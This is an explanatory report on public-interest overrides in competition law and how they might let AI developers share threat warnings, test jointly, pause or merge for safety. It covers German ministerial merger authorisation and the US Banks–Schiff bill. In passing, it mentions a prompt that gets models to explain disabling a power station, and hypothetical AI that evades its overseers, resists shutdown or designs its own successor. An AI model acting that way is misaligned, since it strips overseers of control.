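# Public-interest overrides in competition law and their use for AI risk

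## What a public-interest override is

A public-interest override is a power, found in some statutes, that lets a minister or an authority decide a competition case on a goal other than competition, such as jobs, a stable banking system or national security. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, protects rivalry between firms on the theory that buyers get lower prices, better quality and more choice when several firms compete for their business. It includes merger control, which is the review of mergers, acquisitions and some joint ventures for their effect on competition, and the ban on restrictive agreements, which are agreements between independent firms that restrict competition. Without an override, officials and courts usually consider only competition when they apply either.

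### Merger control and the ban on restrictive agreements

Merger control mostly works in advance. In Germany, for example, firms above a certain size must report a planned deal to the authority and may not complete it until the authority has cleared it or the review period has ended. The aim is to keep market power from arising. According to Belke and Braun's *German Merger Control* (1979), the principle behind the German statute of 1973 was that the authority should stop a firm from gaining or strengthening a dominant position whether or not the firm would ever use it to restrain competition.

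AkzoNobel's attempt to take over Kansai's African paint business is a typical case. AkzoNobel makes Dulux, and Kansai makes Plascon. According to the Competition Commission of South Africa's *Round Table on recent developments in merger control standards* (2024), the two brands competed closely on price, quality and range, and the merged company would have dominated the market. The Commission prohibited the deal, and the Competition Tribunal upheld the prohibition in November 2023, so customers can still switch to Plascon if Dulux becomes more expensive.

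The ban on restrictive agreements applies to firms that stay separate. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Article 101 of the EU Treaty (Article 85 when Belke and Braun wrote) forbids agreements whose "object or effect" is to prevent, restrict or distort competition. A typical case involved an American engineers' association whose code of ethics barred members from bidding against one another on price, so a town that needed a bridge could not compare prices before choosing its engineer. The US Supreme Court held the rule unlawful in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*.

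*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the two ways American courts judge agreements between rivals. Courts assess most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm to it. A narrow group, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, is illegal "per se", which means courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them.

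### The competition test and the people outside it

Officials who review a merger compare the market as it is with the market as the deal would leave it. In Germany they ask whether the deal would "significantly impede effective competition", especially by creating or strengthening a dominant position. Schmittmann notes in *Germany*, a practitioner's guide to the country's merger control, that the law presumes dominance at a market share of 40%, though the firms may rebut the presumption. Officials also look beyond current prices, such as at whether a deal would remove a rival that might have brought out something new. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University said in a 2026 submission to the US antitrust agencies that the central question for agreements between firms is whether a collaboration is likely to reduce consumer welfare, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation.

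This comparison includes sellers as well as buyers. In June 2025 the Federal Cartel Office, Germany's competition authority, blocked the meat group Tönnies from acquiring three slaughterhouses over concerns about regional markets for cattle slaughtering. Farmers need a choice of nearby slaughterhouses to sell their cattle to.

The competition test normally does not cover effects on people who neither buy nor sell in the market. Suppose two cement makers agree to shut half their kilns. Builders pay more for cement, and families who live near the kilns breathe cleaner air. An official applying the test counts the higher price but not the cleaner air, because the families are not customers and clean air is not what the cement makers compete to sell. Leaving out such effects can also favour the firms, since a merger that does not affect prices, quality or choice passes the test even if it puts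 people hundreds of miles away at greater risk of an accident.

The engineers' case shows how firmly a court may hold to this. The association argued that price competition would lead to bad engineering and so endanger public health and safety. That was partly an argument about bystanders, since an unsafe bridge endangers everyone who uses it. The Supreme Court called the defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already judged that competition produces better outcomes, and that a profession could not escape that judgment by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its own field. Felstead sees some room for a different answer on advanced AI, where the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction, but he does not expect a company's lawyers to rely heavily on that argument.

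There are decent reasons for keeping the test narrow. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Public Interest Considerations in Merger Control* (2017) records that most of the national delegations present thought specific policies served other public goals better than competition law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes unsigned answers from antitrust specialists. One wrote that competition agencies have neither the remit nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against other benefits, and that admitting a single outside goal would invite many more. Another wrote that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards and giving safety as the reason.

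Both worries are serious, and anyone drafting an override has to address them. The delegations' point is weaker for AI than it looks, because it assumes that some other body protects the bystander. Felstead reports that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has acknowledged that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical capacity to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or deploy. A legislature can fill such a gap with a safety law, or it can let the people who decide competition cases consider the danger.

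### Overrides and their four types

A public-interest override is a statutory power to decide a competition case on a goal other than competition, either against the result of the competition test or in addition to it. An official who treats a deal leniently to protect jobs, without statutory authority to consider them, is misapplying the test rather than using an override.

Statutes name the other goal in different ways. Some use a broad phrase such as "overriding public interest" and let the decision-maker interpret it. Others list specific grounds, and the OECD's examples are security of energy supply, media plurality and financial stability. A few have a short list that the government can add to when a case seems to need it. The decision-maker also varies. In most OECD countries, the competition authority applies the competition test and a government department or sector regulator deals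 with the public interest. Elsewhere, a single authority does both and has to balance them.

Many merger laws provide for public-interest overrides. *Public Interest in Merger Control*, an article in the *Antitrust Bulletin*, counts thirty-nine merger control regimes with a public-interest component. The OECD reports that its member governments rarely use their overrides, while governments outside it, especially in emerging economies, use them more. Business groups everywhere object that overrides make reviews more expensive and less predictable, and may deter mergers that would have helped competition.

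Overrides can be sorted by what they do and what they cover. A permissive override allows a merger or agreement that competition law would prohibit. A blocking override blocks a merger that the competition test would allow, or attaches conditions to it. A similar power could conceivably apply to agreements.

| | Mergers | Agreements between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **Permits what competition law would stop** | Germany: the economics minister authorises a merger that the Federal Cartel Office has prohibited | United States: Congress exempted firms that share information about cyber threats from antitrust law |
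| **Blocks or conditions what competition law would allow** | South Africa: the authorities require merging firms to give workers or historically disadvantaged people a share in ownership | No actual example known. Hypothetical: a minister forbids two AI developers to pool research that would help someone build a biological weapon |

The German power is the clearest example of a permissive override. The Federal Cartel Office assesses mergers only on competition criteria. If it prohibits a merger, the parties have one month to ask the minister to authorise it on other grounds. Schmittmann counts ten authorisations since 1973, the latest in 2019, and most came with conditions.

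In South Africa, the public-interest assessment has the same legal status as the competition assessment, so the authorities can require changes to a merger even when it satisfies them on competition. The same statute also allows substantial public-interest grounds to count in favour of a merger that raises competition concerns. In the United Kingdom, a minister can intervene in a merger on listed grounds. The table is organised by type of power because one country's law may contain several.

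In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 took the exchange of technical information about cyber threats out of antitrust law so that firms could warn one another. Congress decided this once for a whole class of agreements, so no official weighs each exchange against its effect on competition. Lawyers call such a provision an exemption or an exclusion. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, has published proposals for similar protection for AI developers that work together on safety.

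Exemptions suit agreements because officials seldom review agreements. A large merger has to wait for clearance, so a minister can intervene before it goes ahead and can reverse the authority's decision. Firms that make an agreement usually judge for themselves whether it is lawful, and learn that they were wrong only when somebody sues. A permissive override that applied only after a prohibition, as the German one does, would be of little use to them. The lack of official review probably also explains why there are no real examples of overrides that block agreements. If an agreement does not harm competition, no competition authority will be handling it, and a government that wants to stop it for other reasons will use export controls or criminal law.

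### Efficiency defences, guidance and safety laws

Firms can defend a merger in some ways that don't require an override. In an efficiency defence, they argue that the merger will cut costs or improve products enough to leave customers no worse off. The gain and the loss both concern the market, so the official is still applying the competition test. In a failing-firm defence, they argue that the target would have gone out of business anyway, so the merger itself removes little competition. The OECD's *Public interest considerations in merger control* treats broad efficiency claims and the failing-firm defence as exceptional ways for the public interest to enter the regular merger assessment, which it distinguishes from public-interest clauses. Germany has a similar balancing clause, under which the Federal Cartel Office must clear a merger if the parties prove that it also improves competitive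 conditions, typically on another market, and that this improvement outweighs the harm to competition.

Some safety arguments fit within the competition test. When customers want a safer product, safety is part of quality, and firms that write a common technical standard can argue that they are improving the product. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection thought that a standard-setting organisation might address AI safety under existing law for roughly this reason. The argument fails when a safety measure leaves customers worse off in order to benefit other people. A customer who wants a more capable model this year gains little from a delay that protects people on another continent. An official who approves the delay to protect those people is going beyond the competition test and needs a statutory power to do so.

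Agency guidance is not an override either, because it interprets existing law without changing it. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, which enforce US federal antitrust law, stated that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* (2026) calls the statement a useful model for sharing technical information about threats, but one that probably doesn't settle anything about the pace of AI development or the timing of releases. Such guidance also does not prevent lawsuits by state attorneys general or by private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses.

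A safety law is different again because it binds every firm it covers, whatever the firms would have agreed among themselves. Felstead argues that if a statute required developers to stop work once a model crossed a specified capability threshold, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because a firm that obeys a binding mandate is not conspiring with its rivals. An exemption for a pause only removes a legal obstacle, so the firms still have to want the pause, and a developer that refuses to sign may carry on as before. For that reason, one of the Chamber's contributors preferred regulation in advance to any exemption, a preference that is hard to fault on the narrow question of who is bound. A legislature may still want an override as well if it expects firms to agree on a pause sooner than it can agree on a threshold.

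### Why AI raises the question

Some developers say that reducing catastrophic risk will take coordination that competition law may forbid. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that the prospect of antitrust scrutiny may deter even beneficial cooperation on safety. The concern is strongest for pacing agreements, in which frontier developers (the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level) agree to slow or pause the training or release of more capable models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) explains that a court could view such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support",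 and he asked for an antitrust waiver, as Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Chris Lehane of OpenAI, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, said that the three companies could work together on safety without a waiver, though that is a looser commitment than agreeing to slow down. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way for the leading firms to keep others out. Mergers raise the opposite problem. A government may want to stop a reckless company from buying a laboratory with dangerous capabilities, even where the purchase would hardly change the market and competition law would allow it. Some deals are not reviewed at all. According to Schmittmann, the Federal Cartel Office has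 repeatedly pointed out that certain AI investments fell outside its thresholds for review.

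## Which AI arrangements would need an override

Most of the safety cooperation that AI developers have proposed is probably already lawful in the United States. The clear exceptions are agreements to hold a model back or stop work on it, because they look like the agreements to limit output that antitrust law exists to prevent. Felstead doubts that most other safety work would break the law, even though fear of a lawsuit may deter it. Clearer guidance from enforcers may be enough for that work.

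The arrangements below run roughly from least to most legal risk. The purchase of a developer by a dangerous buyer comes last because the problem in that case is that competition law allows too much.

### Sharing information about threats

Suppose an engineer at one company finds a prompt that makes several companies' models explain how to disable a power station. If she warns the other companies, nobody sells less or charges more. The federal enforcers' 2014 statement and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 both cover this kind of technical material, such as threat signatures and defensive measures. As Mondaq explains, the 2014 statement did not cover prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans.

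The law is less clear when the danger is not a cyber threat. A warning that a model helps people culture a dangerous virus fits poorly within a statute about information systems. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* presumes that existing law permits some sharing of such warnings, but adds that in-house lawyers cannot be sure enough to let researchers call their counterparts at other companies. Companies can also share more than the warning requires. Felstead gives the examples of projected release dates and pricing plans, and notes that a company with access to a rival's unreleased model might infer commercial plans from the model itself.

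The best evidence that doubt about antitrust law stops useful conversations concerns distillation, or training a new model on the outputs of someone else's. American developers say Chinese laboratories do this to their models on an industrial scale. Each developer sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service, so it takes several developers to spot a campaign. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He testified that antitrust law had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

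Meserole speaks for companies that would like legal protection, and the Just Security article comes from people who advised the sponsors of a bill that would provide it. They concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating. Even so, Meserole's account of deterrence is more specific than most, because he described a particular conversation that did not take place.

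The 2015 exemption is temporary. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, Congress has extended it only to 11 December 2026, and the House has voted to extend it through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill. Anyone drafting a similar exemption for AI should decide early whether it will also expire.

### Common safety tests

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models because they feared antitrust regulators. Joint testing doesn't limit anyone's sales, and a court would normally judge it under the rule of reason.

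The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives such projects extra protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to companies that carry out a joint research venture under a contract, and to organisations that set technical standards. If these companies or organisations notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, a plaintiff who wins against them can recover only its actual losses instead of three times that sum. If they win, they may recover their legal fees. Felstead thinks that jointly designed tests for misuse, or shared measures of a model's robustness, would probably qualify.

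The statute is less useful because it requires a contract. Two research teams that informally start comparing results have no contract and have notified nobody. The statute also excludes agreements that restrict how a participant markets or supplies its products. It could cover three developers building a common test for biological risk, but not a promise between them not to sell any model that fails.

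A company that wants more certainty can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department answers that it does not presently intend to sue, that it declines to state its intentions, or that it will sue. Even after the first answer, the department can change its mind, and others can still sue. Felstead suspects that AI developers have not asked because a refusal to state intentions would leave them worse off than not asking. The process often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent warning but matters less for a testing programme that also takes months to set up.

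### Agreed release conditions

Developers might next agree on the requirements a model must meet before they release it. In the version Dario Amodei of Anthropic has in mind, according to Holland & Knight, a model that can, for example, exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate would need specified safety certifications before its developer could train it further or deploy it.

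Whether an arrangement needs an override depends largely on whether each company still makes its own decisions. Developers could publish a common standard and let each company decide whether and when to follow it, which is close to ordinary standard-setting. If they promise one another to withhold any model that falls short, they have agreed on when products reach the market. Holland & Knight expects a court to distinguish sharply between companies that fund safety research together but set their own timetables and companies that slow down together.

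Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is one reason somebody might want a binding agreement. A developer can delay this kind of copying by giving a new model only to trusted partners at first. This achieves little if a rival puts a comparable model on general sale the same week, since the copier needs only one of them. The companies would have to restrict access together, and Just Security warns that a court could treat that as an illegal limit on output.

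Government testing raises the same difficulty. A 2026 executive order called for developers to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review new frontier models before release. Several companies might prefer to allow 90 days, but each would worry that its rivals would release two months sooner. They would run an antitrust risk if they agreed among themselves to wait, but not if Congress required every developer to do so.

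Some terms would put any agreement at legal risk, however good its purpose. Felstead's examples are a minimum price for the safest models, meant to pay for safety research, and a deal in which one laboratory serves businesses while another serves consumers. These are price fixing and market division, which courts treat as illegal per se, and a safety plan needs neither.

### A coordinated pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) is the most developed proposal for a pause. In Felstead's account, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If, for example, one company's model gives real help with making a biological weapon, that company stops training the model, holds back similar ones and does not publish the related research. It notifies the other developers, who also stop work on similar models. The developers then study the capability and add safeguards,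 and they resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

The antitrust problem comes mainly from the other developers, which stop work because a rival's model failed a test. The first company is withholding its own product, as a carmaker might withhold a car with faulty brakes. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and the legal risk depends on who has promised what to whom.

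In the voluntary version, laboratories promise nothing and act in response to public pressure. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only where there is an agreement, and courts have refused to infer one merely because rivals watch and follow each other. This version is therefore fairly safe legally, but there is little reason to think it would work. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, called on all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter but, as Felstead notes, no laboratory paused.

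In a pausing agreement, developers contract to pay an outside body to test their models, to tell one another about failures and to stop work when a failure occurs. This is an agreement between competitors to limit what they develop and sell. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, the US Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such limits as illegal per se.

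In the same judgment, the Court did not apply the per se rule to the plan at issue, which limited television broadcasts of college football games and set their prices, because rivals in a sport must agree on some rules before they can hold a game. It also recognised that judges may hesitate to condemn a type of arrangement they have little experience of. AI developers could rely on the second point, because no court has much experience of safety pauses. The first point would be hard for them to use, since they can plainly sell models without a joint pause. Even if a court did not apply the per se rule, the developers could still lose, as the college football authorities did.

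In a third version, each developer signs a separate contract with an auditor and promises to stop when the auditor reports a failure, in its own model or another developer's. The developers make no direct promises to one another, but one company's failed test still halts another's work. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave it no discretion. In the fourth version, the law requires the pause, which removes the antitrust problem.

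A safety agreement among AI developers could be unlawful even if it escaped the per se rule, because the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* suggests that safety does not count as a benefit under the rule of reason. A judge who follows that decision could accept all of the developers' evidence about the danger and still rule against them.

Felstead also points out that a pause works better if developers can check on one another, must report failures and face penalties for cheating, but that each of these features helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. The developers could hide or weaken the agreement, but then nobody would have much reason to trust it.

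A developer that wants to sign a binding pause needs a statute, either a new one or an existing one such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements for national defence. The research statute does not cover such a pause because it excludes limits on output. Felstead would have Congress amend it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger and are transparent, limited in time and open to review. Business review letters and agency guidance are not enough because they do not change the law. In Europe, Article 101(3) of the EU Treaty exempts some restrictive agreements that meet its conditions.

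### Mergers and promises to stop competing

In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

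OpenAI could stop competing on its own without breaking Section 1, because it would not have agreed with anyone to do so. Its promise to assist the other project would involve an agreement, since that project would have to accept the help and the charter says the details will be worked out in case-by-case agreements. Felstead thinks such an agreement might count as an unlawful limit on output, because one competitor would be withdrawing its products in concert with another. He also notes that the charter does not explain which projects count as safety-conscious or how close to building AGI a project must be. A judge would have trouble telling whether OpenAI had stopped competing for safety reasons or for its own convenience.

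The two companies might merge instead. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids mergers that harm competition, and a merger between two of the few companies at the frontier would remove a major rival. A financially healthy laboratory that stopped competing in order to improve safety could not rely on the failing-firm defence. If the companies could not show that competition would continue, they would need a permissive override like the German minister's.

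### Purchase by a dangerous buyer

A billionaire with no AI business and open contempt for safety testing might buy a frontier developer. The purchase would not change the number of competitors, so officials would have little reason to object under the competition test. The US government can block some foreign purchases on national-security grounds under separate legislation, but that review would not cover an American buyer. The United Kingdom has wider controls on the purchase of AI companies.

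A government that wants to stop such a sale needs a blocking override or a licensing law governing who may run a frontier laboratory. The 2026 argument over waivers does not apply here, because a waiver only removes prohibitions.

### The waiver dispute of 2026

Amodei published his essay on pacing on 12 September 2026. He proposed that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to development, which might apply to the computing power used in training or to the use of AI to improve AI. In a footnote, he mentioned government mediation or antitrust waivers. The Indian Express quotes a more modest request, that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver for conversations is much narrower than one for limits on training, and people responding since then have not always said which they mean.

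Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, responded on 13 September, objecting to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". The next day Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote that existing law dealt with dangerous and defective products. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, the commission's current chairman, made his remark about moat-digging. He did not name Anthropic, and he stressed that he was giving a personal opinion.

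OpenAI's position differed from Anthropic's. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety, and said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said on a podcast on 19 September that the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern.

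Khan, Kanter and Woodward have a good case on warnings and joint tests, but their statements do not show that a binding pause would be lawful. According to Mondaq, each company may slow its own models, but a slowdown that competitors coordinate raises greater concerns. Most antitrust lawyers would probably draw the same line. Ferguson and Gomez worry about who would gain from an exemption. Their concern is a strong argument for letting smaller developers join any scheme and for monitoring its effect on them, but it does not settle whether a pause needs an exemption. The companies seem to think it does. Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

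Guidance could settle some of the easier cases, but the agencies have been slow to issue it. In December 2024 the two federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented. The old guidelines would have helped frontier developers only a little. Their safe harbors covered collaborators with a combined market share of 20% or less and research projects that faced at least three independent rivals. A collaboration between the leading laboratories would probably meet neither condition. The agencies opened a public inquiry into a replacement in 2026, and several research institutes asked them to address AI. According to Just Security, the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by early August. In late September the Justice Department was still considering whether to issue any.

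### The Banks–Schiff bill

When Amodei wrote, Congress already had before it a bill to let AI developers cooperate on security. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The announcement, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and does not mention pauses. But the text of the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would exempt agreements to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI, as well as the exchange of information and assistance.

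Only agreements aimed at a listed risk would qualify. The list includes theft by a hostile state, serious help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, and loss of control over critical infrastructure. It also includes AI that people can no longer properly oversee or shut down, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes one of these outcomes substantially more likely. An agreement to pause after a model began to evade its overseers would therefore qualify, but one to give office workers time to find other jobs would not.

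Suppose three developers agree to stop training a model that has started to design its own successor. Before they stop, they must send the Justice Department a written notice that describes the risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not have to wait for an answer, and the department has no power to approve the plan. The notice stays secret, and the department may use it only to decide whether to seek a court order against the developers.

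If a customer sues, the developers must prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, which the bill defines as allowing other purposes no more than an insubstantial part. An email in which an executive welcomes the chance to save on computing costs would make this harder to prove. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop the pause, either because the developers have failed to prove their purpose or because the pause is likely to increase the listed risks overall, for example by letting a more reckless developer take the lead.

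Anyone drafting an override can learn from the bill's weak points. The bill sets no limit on how long a pause may last. It expressly excludes price-fixing, market division and boycotts only from the exemption for sharing information, although the sponsors' announcement describes these safeguards as if they covered the whole bill. Protection for a pause depends almost entirely on the developers' purpose. If they prove that their purpose is pure and the pause does not increase the listed risks, a court could not stop it on the ground that it harmed customers too much.

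According to a Just Security article, these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. That seems too confident for pauses, because a company's motives are hard to see and a slower race can benefit the leader. The burden of proof may also worry honest developers, who would not learn whether the exemption protected them until after a lawsuit. The bill is still the most concrete answer so far to the competition-law problem that a pause raises.

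The prospects of the AI antitrust exemption are uncertain. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The House had passed its version of the bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, eight days after a Senate vote to begin debate failed (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). By early December, negotiators expected to release a compromise within days, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland). Congressional leaders had agreed to include three measures on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, but no later report on the antitrust exemption has been found.

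Unless the exemption is included in the compromise or passes separately, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Its supporters could reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that George Whitesides, one of the bill's House sponsors, will co-chair a new cross-party group on AI safety.

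### What each arrangement needs

The table gives the position under US law for each arrangement, leaving aside the Banks–Schiff bill.

| Arrangement | Where the legal doubt begins | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing technical cyber threats | Release dates, prices or strategic plans travel with the warning | No override while the 2015 act remains in force |
| Sharing warnings about other AI dangers | The danger falls outside the 2015 act | Guidance |
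| Common safety tests | Companies work without a contract, or share unreleased models | No override; guidance would help with informal work |
| A common release standard that each company may ignore | Companies treat the standard as a promise to one another | Guidance |
| A binding promise to withhold models that fail a test | From the start, because it limits output | A statute |
| A pause that each company decides on alone | Companies reach a private understanding | No override |
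| A pause run through a common auditor | One company's failed test stops another's work | A statute for real certainty; guidance might secure the rule of reason from the agencies |
| A pausing agreement between developers | From the start, with a serious risk of per se illegality | A statute |
| A pause that the law requires | Companies agree on more than the law demands | No override |
| A promise to stop competing and assist a rival | The two companies settle the terms | A statute |
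| A merger of two frontier developers for safety's sake | The merger would harm competition | A statute with a permissive override |
| The purchase of a developer by a dangerous buyer | Competition law may offer no ground to object | A statute with a blocking override, unless foreign-investment law already applies |

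## How a German minister can authorise a prohibited merger

Section 42 of the German Competition Act (GWB) allows the economics minister to permit a prohibited merger through a ministerial authorisation (*Ministererlaubnis*). The German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2007), classes this as an administrative act, even though ministers often have political reasons for granting it. The minister therefore has to follow a set procedure, and a court can overturn the decision.

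### From prohibition to application

Suppose two German companies make software that stops laboratories from ordering the DNA of dangerous viruses. They want to merge because each sees only half of the suspicious orders. The merged company would have nearly the whole market, and laboratories would probably pay more for the software.

The Federal Cartel Office normally has up to five months for a full review, and it cannot clear the merger on the ground that it would stop more dangerous orders. Section 42 becomes available only once the office prohibits the deal, because the minister has no power to step in while the office is still deciding.

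Companies normally have one month from receiving the prohibition to apply in writing to the economics ministry. If they challenge the prohibition in court, the month starts only when the prohibition becomes final. They can therefore go to court first and apply to the minister if they lose, although few deals would survive the wait.

The minister has to accept the office's findings on how the merger would harm competition. She cannot decide that the two products hardly compete, or that a new supplier will soon bring prices down. She judges only whether something else outweighs the harm. This is one of the better features of the German system, because a minister who could revise the findings could make a hard choice look easy by playing down the harm.

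### What can outweigh the harm

Under Section 42, the minister authorises the merger if its advantages to the economy as a whole outweigh the restriction of competition, or if an overriding public interest justifies it. The first ground covers gains that extend well beyond the merging companies, such as a more secure energy supply. The second can cover aims that are not mainly economic, such as public health. The two grounds can overlap, and the DNA companies would probably rely on both.

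*German federal minister overrides the prohibition of a slide bearing business*, a note on a 2019 case about industrial bearings, explains that many kinds of public interest can justify authorising a merger if they have a sufficient effect on the national economy. The companies need not be large. But the minister stressed in that case that an authorisation takes only national aspects into account. Fewer dangerous viruses, for example, would benefit people in both Germany and Brazil, but on this reading only the benefit to Germany would count. The national benefit of reducing a catastrophic AI risk might well be enough, but anyone copying the German wording should decide whether benefits to people abroad count too.

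The companies also have to show that the gain depends on the merger. The DNA companies could perhaps catch the same orders by sharing a list of suspicious customers while still competing on price. If so, the minister would have little reason to let them merge.

The minister must also consider how well the companies can compete in markets outside Germany. This factor does not add a third ground for authorisation, but companies can easily invoke it, since almost any merger between rivals produces a bigger company that can claim to be better placed against foreign competitors. In a clause about AI risk, the same factor could work against the clause's purpose, because developers could use it to justify a merger meant to help them catch up with American or Chinese laboratories, but not one meant to let them slow down.

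Finally, the minister may not authorise a merger that restricts competition so much that it endangers the market-economy order. A single merger between grocers or bearing makers is very unlikely to do that. The limit might matter if a merger gave one company control of something most other businesses needed. That seems conceivable in only a few cases, such as a merger of the last two suppliers of the most capable AI models.

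If either ground applies and the merger stays within this limit, the minister must by law authorise it. In practice, the grounds are so broad that she has wide discretion to decide whether they apply.

### The opinion, the hearing and the deadline

Before deciding, the minister must obtain an opinion from the Monopolies Commission, an independent expert body with five members. The commission considers the harm to competition and the claimed benefits, and recommends whether to authorise the merger. It should deliver its opinion within two months of the ministry's request. The minister must also let the governments of the German states where the companies have their seats comment before deciding.

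The commission's opinion does not bind the minister. In 2002 a state secretary authorised the energy group E.ON's takeover of the gas company Ruhrgas, although both the Federal Cartel Office and the commission had opposed it, as *Die Ministererlaubnis für den Zusammenschluss von Unternehmen* records. Since 2017 a minister who departs from the commission's recommendation has had to give separate written reasons.

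The ministry must also hold a public hearing unless all the parties waive it. A government bill to amend the Competition Act, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026), would move this rule to a new section but keep its substance. Under the bill's wording, the Monopolies Commission has a right to speak at the hearing and explain its opinion. Officials must exclude the public where an open session would endanger public order or an important business secret. An AI case would need such a rule, because evidence that a model can help build a weapon should not be heard in public.

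The minister should decide within four months. If she takes longer, the ministry has to explain the delay to the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. If the companies have not received a decision six months after submitting a complete application, the application counts as refused. The ministry can extend this period by up to two months, but only if the companies ask. By contrast, if the Federal Cartel Office misses its deadline for examining a merger's effect on competition, the merger may go ahead.

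### Conditions without continuous supervision

The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation. Some, such as selling part of the business, must be met before the merger takes effect, and others bind the merged company afterwards. The minister can withdraw the authorisation if the companies obtained it with false information or break a condition. The threat of withdrawal weakens with time, because separating two companies that have shared staff and factories for several years is difficult and may destroy the benefits that justified the merger.

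German law also forbids conditions that place the companies' conduct under continuous supervision. The rule was written for conditions set by the Federal Cartel Office, and Section 42 applies it to the minister. It reflects the view that a competition authority should not end up running a regulated industry. A duty to spend €50 million on research within five years is fairly easy to check, whereas a duty to charge reasonable prices for ever would require somebody to keep judging the company's prices.

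Many conditions fall in between. If a company promises to keep jobs for five years, for example, someone has to check the number of jobs repeatedly. A trustee can do this. *Ministererlaubnis und Bundestag* (2021), by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages), considers whether parliament may also monitor the conditions.

The rule would cause more trouble for AI safety than for most other aims. Suppose a minister let two developers merge because they promised to test every new model for dangerous capabilities and withhold any that failed. Officials would have to look at each model, judge the tests and follow the company's later changes for as long as it developed AI. The rule probably forbids such continuing supervision. A minister could order the companies to fund a safety laboratory instead, but that would not guarantee that anyone acted on its findings.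 A country that wanted continuing safety conditions would have to drop the rule or have a separate AI regulator supervise them under another law.

### Appeals

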